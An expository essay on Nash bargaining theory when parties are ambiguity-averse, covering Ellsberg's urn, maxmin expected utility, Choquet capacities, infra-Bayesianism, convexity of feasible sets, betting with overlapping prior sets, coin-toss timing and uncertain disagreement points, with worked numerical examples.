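# Bargaining among ambiguity-averse agents with maxmin or infra-Bayesian decision rules

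## Bargaining problems and agents who judge by the worst case

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with parties who can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. For example, an employer and a union both lose from a strike but disagree about the wage. The mathematical theory goes back to John Nash. In his version, each party ranks the possible agreements by expected utility, which is the average of how good the outcomes would be for that party, weighted by their probabilities.

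Often the parties have no such probabilities. Two firms that share the rights to an untested drug may think its chance of approval is between 30% and 60% but have no basis for a more precise figure. A cautious firm might then judge each contract by how it does at the unfavourable end of the range. Economists have had a precise theory of such agents since the 1980s, and AI researchers have more recently built a theory of learning on the same rule. Few researchers have studied how Nash's theory changes when some of the bargainers judge by the worst case. Most of what we can say about this comes from combining results proved for other purposes.

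### Nash's problem and its solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, started from the preferences of a single person, who can compare sure things with gambles, such as a Buick for certain with a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac. If the comparisons meet a few consistency conditions, a utility function represents them, and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The unit and zero of this function are arbitrary, since au + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b.

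Each agreement open to two people gives each of them some utility, so it corresponds to a point in the plane. The set of these points is the feasible set, S. Nash assumed that S is compact (bounded, with its edges included) and convex (containing the straight line between any two of its points). The argument for convexity is that the parties can agree to lotteries. If they could agree on A or on B, they could also agree to toss a coin between them, and under expected utility the coin toss lies exactly halfway between the two points. It is less obvious that S stays convex when the parties do not share, or do not have, definite probabilities. The Pareto frontier is the part of the edge of S where neither party can gain without the other losing. The disagreement point, d, gives the utilities the parties get if they fail to agree.

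A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point of S for every such problem. Nash asked which rules satisfy four conditions:

- Pareto optimality. The rule never picks a point if some other feasible point is better for both parties.
- Symmetry. If exchanging the two parties leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same utility. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Invariance to rescaling. Measuring one party's utility in another unit, or from another zero, changes the numbers but not the agreement behind them.
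- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the solution of a large problem is still available in a smaller problem contained in it, with the same disagreement point, it is the solution of the smaller problem too.

Only three of these are numbered assumptions in the 1950 paper. Rescaling enters through the utility functions, whose units Nash did not fix. Later treatments, such as Nakada and Nakamura's *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025), list it as a separate axiom.

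Exactly one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the feasible point that maximises the product of the parties' gains over disagreement,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

among the points where neither party falls below d. The proof is short. Put d at zero and choose the units so that the product-maximising point becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would stay inside the convex set and push the product above 1. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, has one side along it, and treats the two parties alike. If the square were the feasible set, Pareto optimality and symmetry would leave (1, 1) as the only candidate. Now shrink the square back to the original set. The point (1, 1) is still there, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is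 still the solution.

Suppose Ann and Ben can divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Ann's utility is the number of dollars she gets. Ben's is the square root of the number he gets, so each further dollar matters less to him than the one before. If Ann gets x, the product of their utility gains is x√(100 − x), which peaks at about $66.67, leaving Ben $33.33. If both had utility equal to dollars, they would split the money evenly. If Ann also had a sure $20 to fall back on, the product would be (x − 20)(100 − x), which peaks at $60.

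In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine small goods between them and can barter but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's table of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The two gains are not comparable. Doubling all of Jack's utilities would double the product of the gains for every possible trade, so the solution would stay the same.

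### Monotonic solutions

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has drawn the most objections. Nakada and Nakamura quote the economist William Thomson, who asks why the compromise should not move against a party when the options removed are mostly ones that favoured it. Such doubts led to rival solutions. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also determines a unique rule. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point on the frontier where each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. The egalitarian solution is the frontier point where the parties' gains in utility are equal, which makes sense only if their units are comparable. In the example with Ben's square root, Ann gets $61.80 under the first rule and $9.51 under the second, and the second figure would change if Ben's utility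 were measured in other units.

Both rules are monotonic, meaning that no party loses when the feasible set grows. Driesen, Lombardi and Peters (2016), in *Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining*, define the property for problems in which each party's best possible utility is 1. The restriction matters for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because its formula depends on those best utilities.

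Nash's solution is not monotonic. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). The product of the parties' gains is highest at (0.5, 1). Adding a corner at (1, 0.7) keeps every earlier outcome feasible, but the product is now highest at the new corner, and the second party drops from 1 to 0.7. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both parties rise from about 0.67 to about 0.81. Caution about probabilities changes the size and shape of the feasible set, so much of what one can prove about its effects depends on whether the solution is monotonic.

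### Ellsberg's urn

Ambiguity is uncertainty that an agent does not reduce to a single probability distribution. Many authors call it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty" in 1921. The label is slightly misleading. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that Knight's distinction was about whether objective probabilities exist, and that he thought people without them would form probability estimates anyway.

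Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that people sometimes do not. Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the subject chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
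|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

The most common answers are I over II and IV over III, but no probabilities for the colors are consistent with both. Someone who prefers I to II because it has a better chance of winning must think red is more probable than black. Someone who prefers IV to III for the same reason must think black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red. The answers also violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms the statistician Leonard Savage proposed for rational choice, which says that a payoff two bets have in common should not affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in the yellow payoff, which is the same for both bets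 within each pair.

Ellsberg put such bets to colleagues as hypothetical choices and gave them time to reconsider. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey willingly violated them, as did Savage when Ellsberg last asked him. These few eminent theorists were not a random sample, but their answers show that people can understand the axioms, see the conflict, and still stand by their choices. Machina and Siniscalchi report that later experiments confirmed the typical pattern, now called ambiguity aversion. These findings do not settle whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable. Howard Raiffa, whose own first answers tended to violate the axioms, concluded that people need more practice in obeying them.

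The answers reflect caution about the probabilities, not pessimism about the outcomes. All four bets have the same worst outcome, $0, and the same best, $100, so a person who looked only at outcomes would be indifferent among them. A subject knows that the chance of red is 1/3, which leaves a family of possible distributions, (1/3, q, 2/3 − q) for red, black and yellow, with q anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Ellsberg's own rule scored each bet by a weighted average of its expected utility under the subject's best guess at the distribution and its lowest expected utility over the family.

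### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, did without the best guess and gave the resulting rule a foundation in axioms. The paper appeared in a journal in 1989, the date by which economists usually cite it. The agent has a utility function u and a prior set C, a closed convex set of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. (Other authors call C a credal set.) An act f is a plan that fixes what happens in each state. In bargaining, it says what each party receives in each state. The agent values f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

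V(f) = minimum over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

With utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing, urn bets I to IV are worth 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, respectively. Bet I is therefore better than II, and IV is better than III, which matches the common answers.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are mostly the usual ones, with two exceptions. First, they replace Savage-style independence with a weaker condition, certainty-independence. Under this condition, a preference for f over g must survive mixing both acts, in the same proportions, with the same constant act, which has the same result in every state. The standard axiom requires this for mixtures with any act, and they object that it leaves no room for hedging, since a third act may offset the risks of g but not those of f. Second, they assume uncertainty aversion, which means that if f and g are equally good, a mixture of the two is at least as good as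 either. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves exactly as if it followed the maxmin rule for some utility function and some prior set. The prior set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between everything.

Suppose the untested drug will be either approved or rejected, again with invented figures. Let the prior set contain every distribution under which the chance of approval is between 0.3 and 0.6, and let utility equal money. Contract A pays 100 on approval and nothing otherwise, so its lowest expected value is 30, at an approval chance of 0.3. Contract B pays 100 on rejection and nothing otherwise, so its lowest expected value is 40, at an approval chance of 0.6. Half of each contract together pays 50 in either case and is therefore worth 50, more than 35, the average of 30 and 40. The agent uses an approval chance of 0.3 to evaluate A and 0.6 to evaluate B, so changing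 the terms of a deal can change the probability a party uses to judge it.

Three properties of V matter most when such agents bargain. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove them as steps towards their theorem, and all three are easy to see directly. Here f and g denote the utilities that two acts yield in each state.

First, V is concave. For any weight t between 0 and 1,

V(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ tV(f) + (1 − t)V(g).

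The left side of the inequality uses the single distribution that is worst for the whole mixture, while the right side uses the worst distribution for each act separately, so the right side can be lower but never higher. The acts are mixed state by state, as in a contract that pays half of what A pays plus half of what B pays. The inequality is strict whenever the acts hedge each other, as A and B do.

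Second, V(au + b) = aV(u) + b for any positive a and any constant b. Adding a constant changes the expectation by the same amount under every distribution, and multiplying by a positive factor does not change which distribution gives the lowest expectation. So the unit and zero of a maxmin agent's utility are as arbitrary as those of an agent in Nash's theory, and Nash's rescaling axiom still makes sense. The factor must be positive. A party that owes the 100 on approval, instead of receiving it, values its position at −60, not −30, because the worst case is now at the other end of the range. The amount added must also be the same in every outcome. Adding B's payments to A's raises the value from 30 to 100, not to 70.

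Third, if an act has the same expected utility under every distribution in C, V equals that expected utility. This covers acts with the same result in every state, lotteries with known odds, and bets on events whose probability the agent knows, such as drawing the red ball. Nash's original theory is therefore a special case. If the agreements and the disagreement outcome involve only known odds, a maxmin agent bargains like an expected-utility maximizer.

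### Capacities and their cores

Some of the bargaining literature writes the same kind of preferences in another notation. *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (Schmeidler, 1989) replaces the probability distribution with a capacity, v, which gives every event a number between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets a smaller number than any event it contains. The numbers for an event and its complement need not add up to 1. For the drug, v(approval) could be 0.3 and v(rejection) 0.4, with the missing 0.3 reflecting the ambiguity.

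An agent with a capacity values an act by starting with its worst utility and adding each further step up in utility, multiplied by the capacity of the set of states where the act does at least that well. This sum is the Choquet integral. If approval has capacity 0.3, a contract that pays 100 on approval and 40 on rejection is worth 40 + 60 × 0.3 = 58. The maxmin rule with approval chances from 0.3 to 0.6 gives the same value, because the worst case is 0.3 and 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58.

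The match follows from a theorem of Schmeidler's, on which Driesen and colleagues build their bargaining model. A capacity v is convex if v(E) + v(F) ≤ v(E or F) + v(E and F) for all events E and F. Its core is the set of probability distributions that give every event at least as much as v does, which for the drug is the range from 0.3 to 0.6. By Schmeidler's theorem, the Choquet value of every act equals its worst expected value over the core exactly when the capacity is convex. An agent who judges acts by Choquet value with a convex capacity is therefore a maxmin agent whose set of distributions is the core, and results about one description carry over to the other.

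The translation does not always work in reverse. With two states, every prior set is the core of a convex capacity, but Gilboa and Schmeidler warn that this may fail with three or more. Suppose an agent is sure that states 1 and 2 are equally likely but knows only that their common probability lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest probabilities of each event form a convex capacity, but its core also contains distributions such as (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), in which states 1 and 2 are not equally likely. A bet that wins 1 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2 is worth 0 to the agent but −0.2 when evaluated with the capacity. A theorem about convex capacities therefore covers many maxmin agents, but not all.

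### The worst case and the worst-off person

The egalitarian solution and the maxmin rule take minimums over different things. When parties can always throw utility away, the egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain of any party as large as possible, so its minimum is over persons. The minimum in V is over probability distributions, and each party takes it separately, before the parties are compared. Suppose one drug firm gets contract A, the other gets contract B, and both have the prior set from 0.3 to 0.6. The first firm's value is 30, at an approval chance of 0.3, and the second's is 40, at an approval chance of 0.6. No single distribution makes both figures correct. The bargaining solution is applied only after these values are calculated. Nash's solution multiplies the two numbers in the pair (30, 40), while the egalitarian solution uses the smaller. One can therefore apply Nash's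 solution to maxmin agents, or the egalitarian solution to expected-utility maximisers, without inconsistency.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed with artificial agents in mind, uses the same worst-case expectation, but its reason for using sets of distributions differs from Ellsberg's. Proofs that a learning agent will eventually do well usually assume that one of its hypotheses is a true description of its environment. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) call this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent and any family of hypotheses containing an exact description would be intractably large. In their framework, a hypothesis assigns to each action a closed convex set of distributions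 over what the agent may observe next, so it can be true without being complete. In one of their examples, a household robot can describe its own movements and the objects it handles with fixed probabilities, but can describe the people around it only with a set of distributions. The hypothesis is true as long as the actual distribution always lies in the set, even if it shifts in response to what the robot has done before. The agent then aims for the best reward it can guarantee if the hypothesis is true. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a claim about the world that experience can refute, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's prior set, on their main reading, summarizes one agent's preferences and is neither true nor false. Fuller versions of the theory also attach a constant, or offset, to each measure in the set, chiefly so that the agent can take in new information without contradicting its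 earlier plans.

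## Which agreements are possible when beliefs are sets of probabilities

Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex. Checking whether this holds for cautious parties requires building the set from the agreements open to them. Driesen and colleagues do this for parties who divide one unit of a good, such as a sum of money, without knowing which of several states of the world will occur. In each state, an act gives each party a share or a lottery over shares. An employer and a union, for example, could make next year's wage depend on how the economy does. Each party cares only about its own share. Its utility rises from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole unit and is concave, so the same increase in its share never adds more utility when it already has more. Every act has a value for each party, and the feasible set S contains every combination of values that acts can produce.

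Some acts give each party a fixed share regardless of the state. The combinations they produce form the riskless set, which is always part of S. If S equals the riskless set, the parties gain nothing by making their shares depend on the state.

### Differing beliefs enlarge the set

Suppose first that the parties maximize expected utility and all assign the same probabilities to the states. They could replace each party's uncertain share with its average under those probabilities. The averages sum to at most one unit, and a party with concave utility finds the average at least as good as the uncertain share. State-dependent agreements therefore add nothing to S.

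Now suppose Ann thinks state 1 is more likely than Ben does. Starting from a fixed division, Ann can take slightly more in state 1 and leave Ben slightly more in the other states, at a rate that makes both expect to gain. Driesen and colleagues prove that S equals the riskless set if and only if all parties have the same probabilities. Whether or not the parties' probabilities agree, S is compact and convex. It is also comprehensive, meaning that if a combination of utilities is feasible, so is any combination with lower utilities, down to zero. This holds because parties can throw some of the good away.

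Extreme disagreement can give S an edge along which one party's utility rises while the other's stays at its maximum. Suppose Ann is certain of state 1, Ben thinks the two states are equally likely, and both have linear utility. Ann can then give Ben the whole unit in state 2 without lowering her own expected utility. With Ann's utility first, the corners of S are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the edge runs from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). Such edges cannot occur if every party gives every state a positive probability.

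### Worst-case evaluation keeps the set convex

For maxmin agents, convexity follows from the concavity of the worst-case value V. Given any two acts f and g and a weight t between 0 and 1, we need an act that gives every party exactly t times its value for f plus (1 − t) times its value for g.

1. Let h be the act that gives each party, in each state, t times its share under f plus 1 − t times its share under g. The shares add up to no more than one unit in any state, so h is a possible agreement.
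2. Because u is concave, each party's utility from h in each state is at least t times its utility from f plus 1 − t times its utility from g.
3. Raising utility in every state cannot lower the worst-case expectation. So V(h) is at least the value of the mixed utilities, which by the concavity of V is at least tV(f) + (1 − t)V(g).
4. If h gives some party more than the target, that party can discard part of its share so that its utility shrinks by the same factor in every state. V shrinks by that factor too, so the parties can hit the target exactly.

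Driesen and colleagues prove the result for parties with convex capacities. They use convexity only to write the value of an act as a minimum over the core, so the same proof works for any set of priors, including sets that are not the core of any convex capacity. The parties can mix two agreements by dividing the good, so they do not need a coin toss.

Without convex capacities, the result can fail. In the paper's example, there are two states, and both parties have linear utility and assign a capacity of 0.9 to state 1 and 0.5 to state 2. If Ann gets the unit in state 1 and Ben gets it in state 2, their values are (0.9, 0.5). If they swap, the values are (0.5, 0.9). The midpoint is (0.7, 0.7), but no act produces it. Mixing the two acts equally gives each party half the unit in both states, which is worth only 0.5. The highest equal values they can reach are about (0.64, 0.64), when Ann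 gets 5/7 of the unit in state 1 and nothing in state 2.

These parties are ambiguity-seeking. Their numbers for the two states add up to 1.4, while those of a convex capacity would add up to at most 1. The Choquet value of an act is then its *highest* expected utility when the chance of state 1 ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. Hedging can only help a maxmin agent, but it makes these parties worse off because it removes the uncertainty they are optimistic about.

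S can be convex even when both parties are ambiguity seeking. Suppose Ann's capacity is 3/4 for state 1 and 3/5 for state 2, while Ben's is 3/5 for state 1 and 3/4 for state 2. Each capacity sums to more than 1 across the two states. A bet that Ann wins in state 1 and Ben wins in state 2 gives both parties 3/4. The opposite bet gives both only 3/5, which falls inside the set that the first bet already makes possible, so S is convex.

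### When the parties can gain from a bet

Disagreement about probabilities enlarges the feasible set of expected-utility maximizers, but ambiguity can cancel this effect. Suppose there are two states, and Ann and Ben divide one unit, with each person's utility equal to their share. Under any fixed division of the whole unit, their utilities add up to 1, and an even split gives each 0.5. They could instead make a bet that gives Ann everything in state 1 and Ben everything in state 2. The table shows what this bet is worth to each of them under different invented beliefs.

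| Ann's chance of state 1 | Ben's chance of state 1 | Value to Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | (0.7, 0.7) |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 | (0.4, 0.4) |

In the second row, Ann evaluates the bet with a 0.6 chance of state 1, and Ben with a 0.6 chance of state 2. Their gain shrinks as the ranges widen, even though the midpoint of each person's range, and in that sense their disagreement, is the same in all four rows. In the third row, the bet is no better than an even split, and in the fourth it is worse. The two values add up to 1 plus Ann's lowest chance of state 1 minus Ben's highest, so the bet beats an even split only if there is a gap between the ranges.

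Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Sharing Beliefs* (1999; journal version 2000). They consider any number of maxmin agents dividing a single good whose total amount is the same in every state. They assume that each agent's utility is differentiable, strictly increasing and strictly concave, and that every distribution in every prior set gives each state a positive probability. If at least one distribution belongs to all the prior sets, every Pareto-optimal division gives each agent the same amount in every state, so nobody bets. If no distribution belongs to all the sets, then starting from any such fixed division in which everyone gets something, some bet is a Pareto improvement.

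The first half follows from the averaging argument for expected-utility maximizers. Let q be a distribution that belongs to every agent's set. An agent's worst-case value for an uncertain share is at most the share's expected utility under q, which is at most the utility of the share's average under q. Replacing every uncertain share with its average under q therefore hurts no one and strictly benefits anyone whose share varied.

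If two agents' closed convex sets of priors do not overlap, a plane separates them, by a standard theorem of geometry. The plane defines a bet with a positive expected payoff under every distribution in the first agent's set and a negative one under every distribution in the second's. The first agent takes the bet and the second takes the opposite side. At small enough stakes, utility is almost linear, so both expect to gain even if they are risk-averse. Billot and colleagues extend the separation theorem to any number of sets.

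With more than two parties, all of them may accept a bet even if every pair shares a distribution. Suppose there are three states and three parties. Ann is sure that state 3 has a chance of exactly 1/4, Ben is sure that state 1 does, and Carol is sure that state 2 does. Each thinks the chances of the other two states lie between 1/4 and 1/2. Any two of them share a distribution (Ann and Ben, for example, can both accept chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4), so no two would bet with each other. But the three have no distribution in common, because a shared distribution would have to give every state a chance of 1/4. Now suppose each party pays two cents if the state whose chance it is sure of occurs, and receives one cent otherwise. The payments balance in every state, and each party expects to gain a quarter of a cent under every distribution in its prior set.

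For smooth utility functions, the theorem also extends the result of Driesen and colleagues. With a single good and a fixed total, the feasible set of maxmin agents equals the riskless set exactly when their prior sets share a distribution. Parties with different prior sets can therefore face the same bargaining problem as parties who agree completely. Billot and colleagues call this a "grey area" between agreeing and disagreeing. They argue that it helps explain why people bet so little, since expected-utility maximizers would bet on almost every difference of opinion.

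Overlapping prior sets rule out bets that create uncertainty, but when the total is not fixed, the parties may still agree on how to share the uncertainty that already exists. If they are dividing the profits from an untested drug, the total depends on whether regulators approve the drug, and someone has to bear that uncertainty. The parties may then want shares that depend on the regulators' decision, even if their prior sets are identical, because one of them may be better able to bear a bad outcome.

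*Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024) shows that when the number of states is large, two agents can improve on the existing allocation by more than a set margin only if at least one agent's prior set has a small volume. But volume is a crude measure of an agent's caution, because an agent who knows the exact probability of a single event has a prior set of volume zero, however little it knows about everything else.

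### A coin before or after the state

If the good is indivisible, the parties may need a coin toss to reach a compromise. Suppose Ann and Ben both want an item that is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and both think the chance of state 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Under contract X, Ann gets the item in state 1 and Ben gets it in state 2. Each values this contract at 0.3, because Ann's worst case is a 0.3 chance of state 1 and Ben's is a 0.3 chance of state 2. Contract Y, which reverses the roles, is also worth 0.3 to each. If they instead wait until they know the state and then toss a fair coin for the item, each has a 50% chance of getting it in either state, which is worth 0.5 to each under every distribution in the prior set.

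They could also toss the coin first and sign X if it lands heads and Y if it lands tails. The item would then go to:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann | Ben |
| Tails | Ben | Ann |

Ann can value this in two ways. Going by columns, she has a 50% chance in each state, so the arrangement is worth 0.5. Going by rows, she gets either X or Y, each worth 0.3, so the arrangement is worth 0.3. With a single probability p for state 1, both methods would give 0.5, since the average of p and 1 − p is 0.5. A maxmin agent who goes by rows takes the worst case separately for each coin result, using a 0.3 chance of state 1 after heads and a 0.7 chance after tails.

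Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, call a coin toss before the state is determined *ex ante* randomization and a toss afterward *ex post* randomization. The difference matters only if the toss decides between ambiguous options. If Ann gets the item on heads and Ben gets it on tails, whatever the state, each has a 50% chance under either method.

Most theories of ambiguity follow a framework that Anscombe and Aumann introduced in 1963, in which the state is determined first and then leads to a lottery with known odds, such as a coin toss. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, build a theory in which the coin is tossed first, and argue that the right order depends on the application. In their theory, a maxmin-style agent finds the arrangement in the table as ambiguous as X or Y alone.

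### Is a coin tossed first worth anything?

Raiffa criticized ambiguity aversion in 1961 by arguing that anyone facing an ambiguous bet can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide which side to take. Ellsberg's subjects would then have had no reason to avoid the unknown urn. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that this assumes the agent considers each state separately and sees that the coin gives an even chance of winning in all of them. Someone who thinks the state will be settled after the toss may find it just as natural to consider each result of the toss separately, and each result leaves them with an ambiguous bet. Raiffa's argument also assumes that the agent will stick to the result of the toss.

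Saito's theory allows both views. A parameter δ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the agent believes that randomizing removes ambiguity. The value of a toss is δ times its value by columns plus 1 − δ times its value by rows. In the example, a toss between X and Y is worth 0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ), or 0.3 + 0.2δ. One can estimate δ from an agent's choices, because it affects how much the agent will pay to keep several options open.

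In Ke and Zhang's (2020) *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, the value of the toss depends on when the unknown probabilities are settled. The agent has a collection of sets of priors, called scenarios. It believes that one scenario is already in force before it acts, and that a distribution from that scenario will be selected afterwards. It therefore assumes the worst scenario for the lottery as a whole, and then the worst distribution within that scenario for each act separately. If Ann thinks the chance of state 1 is already fixed somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, each scenario contains one distribution and the toss is worth 0.5 to her. If she thinks nothing is fixed yet, the whole range is a single scenario and the toss is worth 0.3. If she thinks it is fixed only whether the chance is below or above 0.5, there are two scenarios and the toss is worth 0.4. Contract X alone is worth 0.3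 to her in all three cases.

This seems to me the most useful way to think about the disagreement, because it replaces a question of taste with a factual one. When two firms toss a coin, an untested drug's chemistry is already fixed, but next year's regulators may not have been appointed yet.

 On this view, Raiffa's hedge works for uncertainty of the first kind but not the second.

Akita and Nakamura go further and argue that people may dislike having a coin choose between two bets, even if it is tossed before the uncertainty is resolved. For example, someone who knows neither Athens nor Beijing might face a bet on the temperature in each city. If a coin chooses between them, the person still gets an ambiguous bet, and now the weather in both cities matters. In their model, the agent can narrow its prior set at a cost and chooses the set that suits the decision at hand. A toss between two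 bets forces it to use one set for both. In one of their examples, two opposite bets are each worth 1/2 to the agent, but a fair toss between them is worth only 1/4. An agent with a single fixed prior set is a special case. It is neutral toward the toss and values it at exactly the average of the two bets.

Agents who go by columns also face a problem. Ann and Ben may value the toss at 0.5, but if it lands heads, they hold contract X, which is then worth only 0.3 to each. Saito cites Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey's result that agents have no preference for randomization if they are dynamically consistent, meaning that their later preferences agree with their earlier plans.

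*Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) tested, with more than 400 subjects, whether people choose differently when a die is rolled before an uncertain draw rather than after it. One bag held a red and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colors. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one. When subjects made a single choice, 50% took the known bag. Other subjects chose a bag for each color, and a die decided which choice counted. Taking the unknown bag both times guaranteed a 50% chance of €10.20, whichever chip was drawn. Only 29% took the known bag both times when the die was rolled before the draw, and 25% when it was rolled after, a difference that was not statistically significant.

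About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects behaved as if the die removed the ambiguity, and the order hardly mattered to them. In a smaller follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag after the randomization, which by Ke and Zhang's reasoning should have made the hedge useless. Ambiguity-averse choices were still 11 percentage points less common than among subjects who made a single choice, but the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.093). Bets of ten euros are also a poor guide to how firms or carefully designed agents would value a contract.

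### What "allow lotteries" does to the feasible set

When maxmin agents use Nash's coin toss to choose between two agreements, the effect depends on whether they toss the coin before or after the state is realized. If they toss it afterward, each party gets at least the average of its values for the two agreements, and more if the agreements hedge each other. With free disposal, the feasible set is then convex, and it can be larger than the set formed by drawing straight lines between the original agreements.

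Suppose two firms can fund only one of two projects and must choose before they know whether a drug will be approved. The first project pays each firm 1 if the drug is approved, and the second pays each firm 1 if it is rejected. If both firms put the chance of approval between 0.3 and 0.7, either project gives each firm a worst-case expected payoff of 0.3. They could also toss a coin to choose the project. A firm that finds the worst case for each project and then averages over the coin still values this at 0.3. A firm that averages over the coin first and then finds the worst case values it at 0.5. The feasible set therefore depends on which order each firm uses, as well as on the projects, the payoffs and the prior sets.

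The set's convexity is less fragile than its size. Agents who are neutral about a coin tossed first value it at exactly the average, as in Nash's theory. Agents like those Saito or Ke and Zhang describe value it at the average or more, so free disposal again makes the set convex. Only agents who dislike the toss, as in Akita and Nakamura's model, can value it at less than the average, and for them adding such lotteries does not guarantee a convex set.

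## Disagreement outcomes of uncertain value

Nash's disagreement point is a pair of known numbers, but the outcome of disagreement is often uncertain. Parties to a lawsuit who don't settle can't be sure what a court will decide, and if wage talks fail, nobody knows how long the strike will last. Parties who maximize expected utility can replace such an outcome with its expected utility and apply Nash's theory as usual. For maxmin parties, "take the worst case" can mean two things here, which can move a settlement in opposite directions.

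### One lawsuit, two worst cases

Suppose two parties dispute a sum of 1, and each has utility equal to money. They can settle and divide the whole sum. At trial, the winner gets 0.8, the loser gets nothing, and legal costs consume the rest. If both think party 1 has a 50% chance of winning, a trial is worth 0.4 to each. Settling saves 0.2, which the Nash solution splits evenly, so each party gets 0.5. If the parties' disagreement values are d₁ and d₂, party 1's share is (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2, so raising d₁ by 0.1 raises its settlement by 0.05.

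Now suppose party 1 is a maxmin agent who knows only that its chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7. Its lowest expected payoff from a trial is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is its *worst-case fallback*. Party 2 still values the trial at 0.4, so the surplus is 0.36 and party 1 settles for 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42. If party 2 has the same prior set, both fallbacks are 0.24 and the parties split the sum evenly again, but the surplus has grown from 0.2 to 0.52. Legal costs still account for 0.2 of the surplus, and the other 0.32 is what the two parties together would pay to avoid the ambiguity of a trial. Party 1 would now accept any share above 0.24, and party 2 would concede up to 0.76, whereas with known odds the limits were 0.4 and 0.6.

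Party 1 can also apply its rule to the difference between settling and going to trial. If it settles for a, it gains a − 0.8 compared with a trial it would have won and a compared with one it would have lost. If its chance of winning is p, its expected gain is a − 0.8p. This is lowest when p is 0.7, the highest chance in its range, so the *worst-case gain* is a − 0.56. Party 1 therefore bargains as if the trial were worth 0.56. If both parties reason this way, they need 1.12 between them, so no fixed division of 1 will satisfy both.

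| Who has the prior set | Settlement using worst-case fallbacks | Settlement using worst-case gains |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Party 1 only | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| Both | (0.5, 0.5) | none |

The same caution leaves party 1 worse off by 0.08 in one column and better off by 0.08 in the other. When both parties look at gains, even moderate ambiguity prevents a settlement. They can agree on an even split only if the range is no wider than 0.375 to 0.625.

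With a single probability distribution, the expected gain equals the difference between the two expected values, so the two methods agree. With a prior set, the worst-case gain can only be the smaller of the two. Because V is concave and scales with its argument, V(f + g) = 2V(f/2 + g/2) ≥ V(f) + V(g). Taking f as the agreement minus the disagreement outcome, and g as the disagreement outcome, gives

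V(a − d) ≤ V(a) − V(d).

Every agreement that passes the test on gains therefore also passes the test on values, but many pass only the test on values. The inequality also holds when the agreement itself is ambiguous.

### Which comparison fits

Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin agent ranks whole acts, so it compares a settlement with a trial and prefers whichever has the higher V. This fits the role of the disagreement point in bargaining, where, as Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, an agreement needs everyone's consent but any party can bring about disagreement alone. Either party can choose to go to court, and a maxmin party values that option at 0.24. If both parties insisted on a positive worst-case gain from settling rather than going to trial, they would turn down an even split worth 0.5 to each and end up with a trial,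 which both rank lower.

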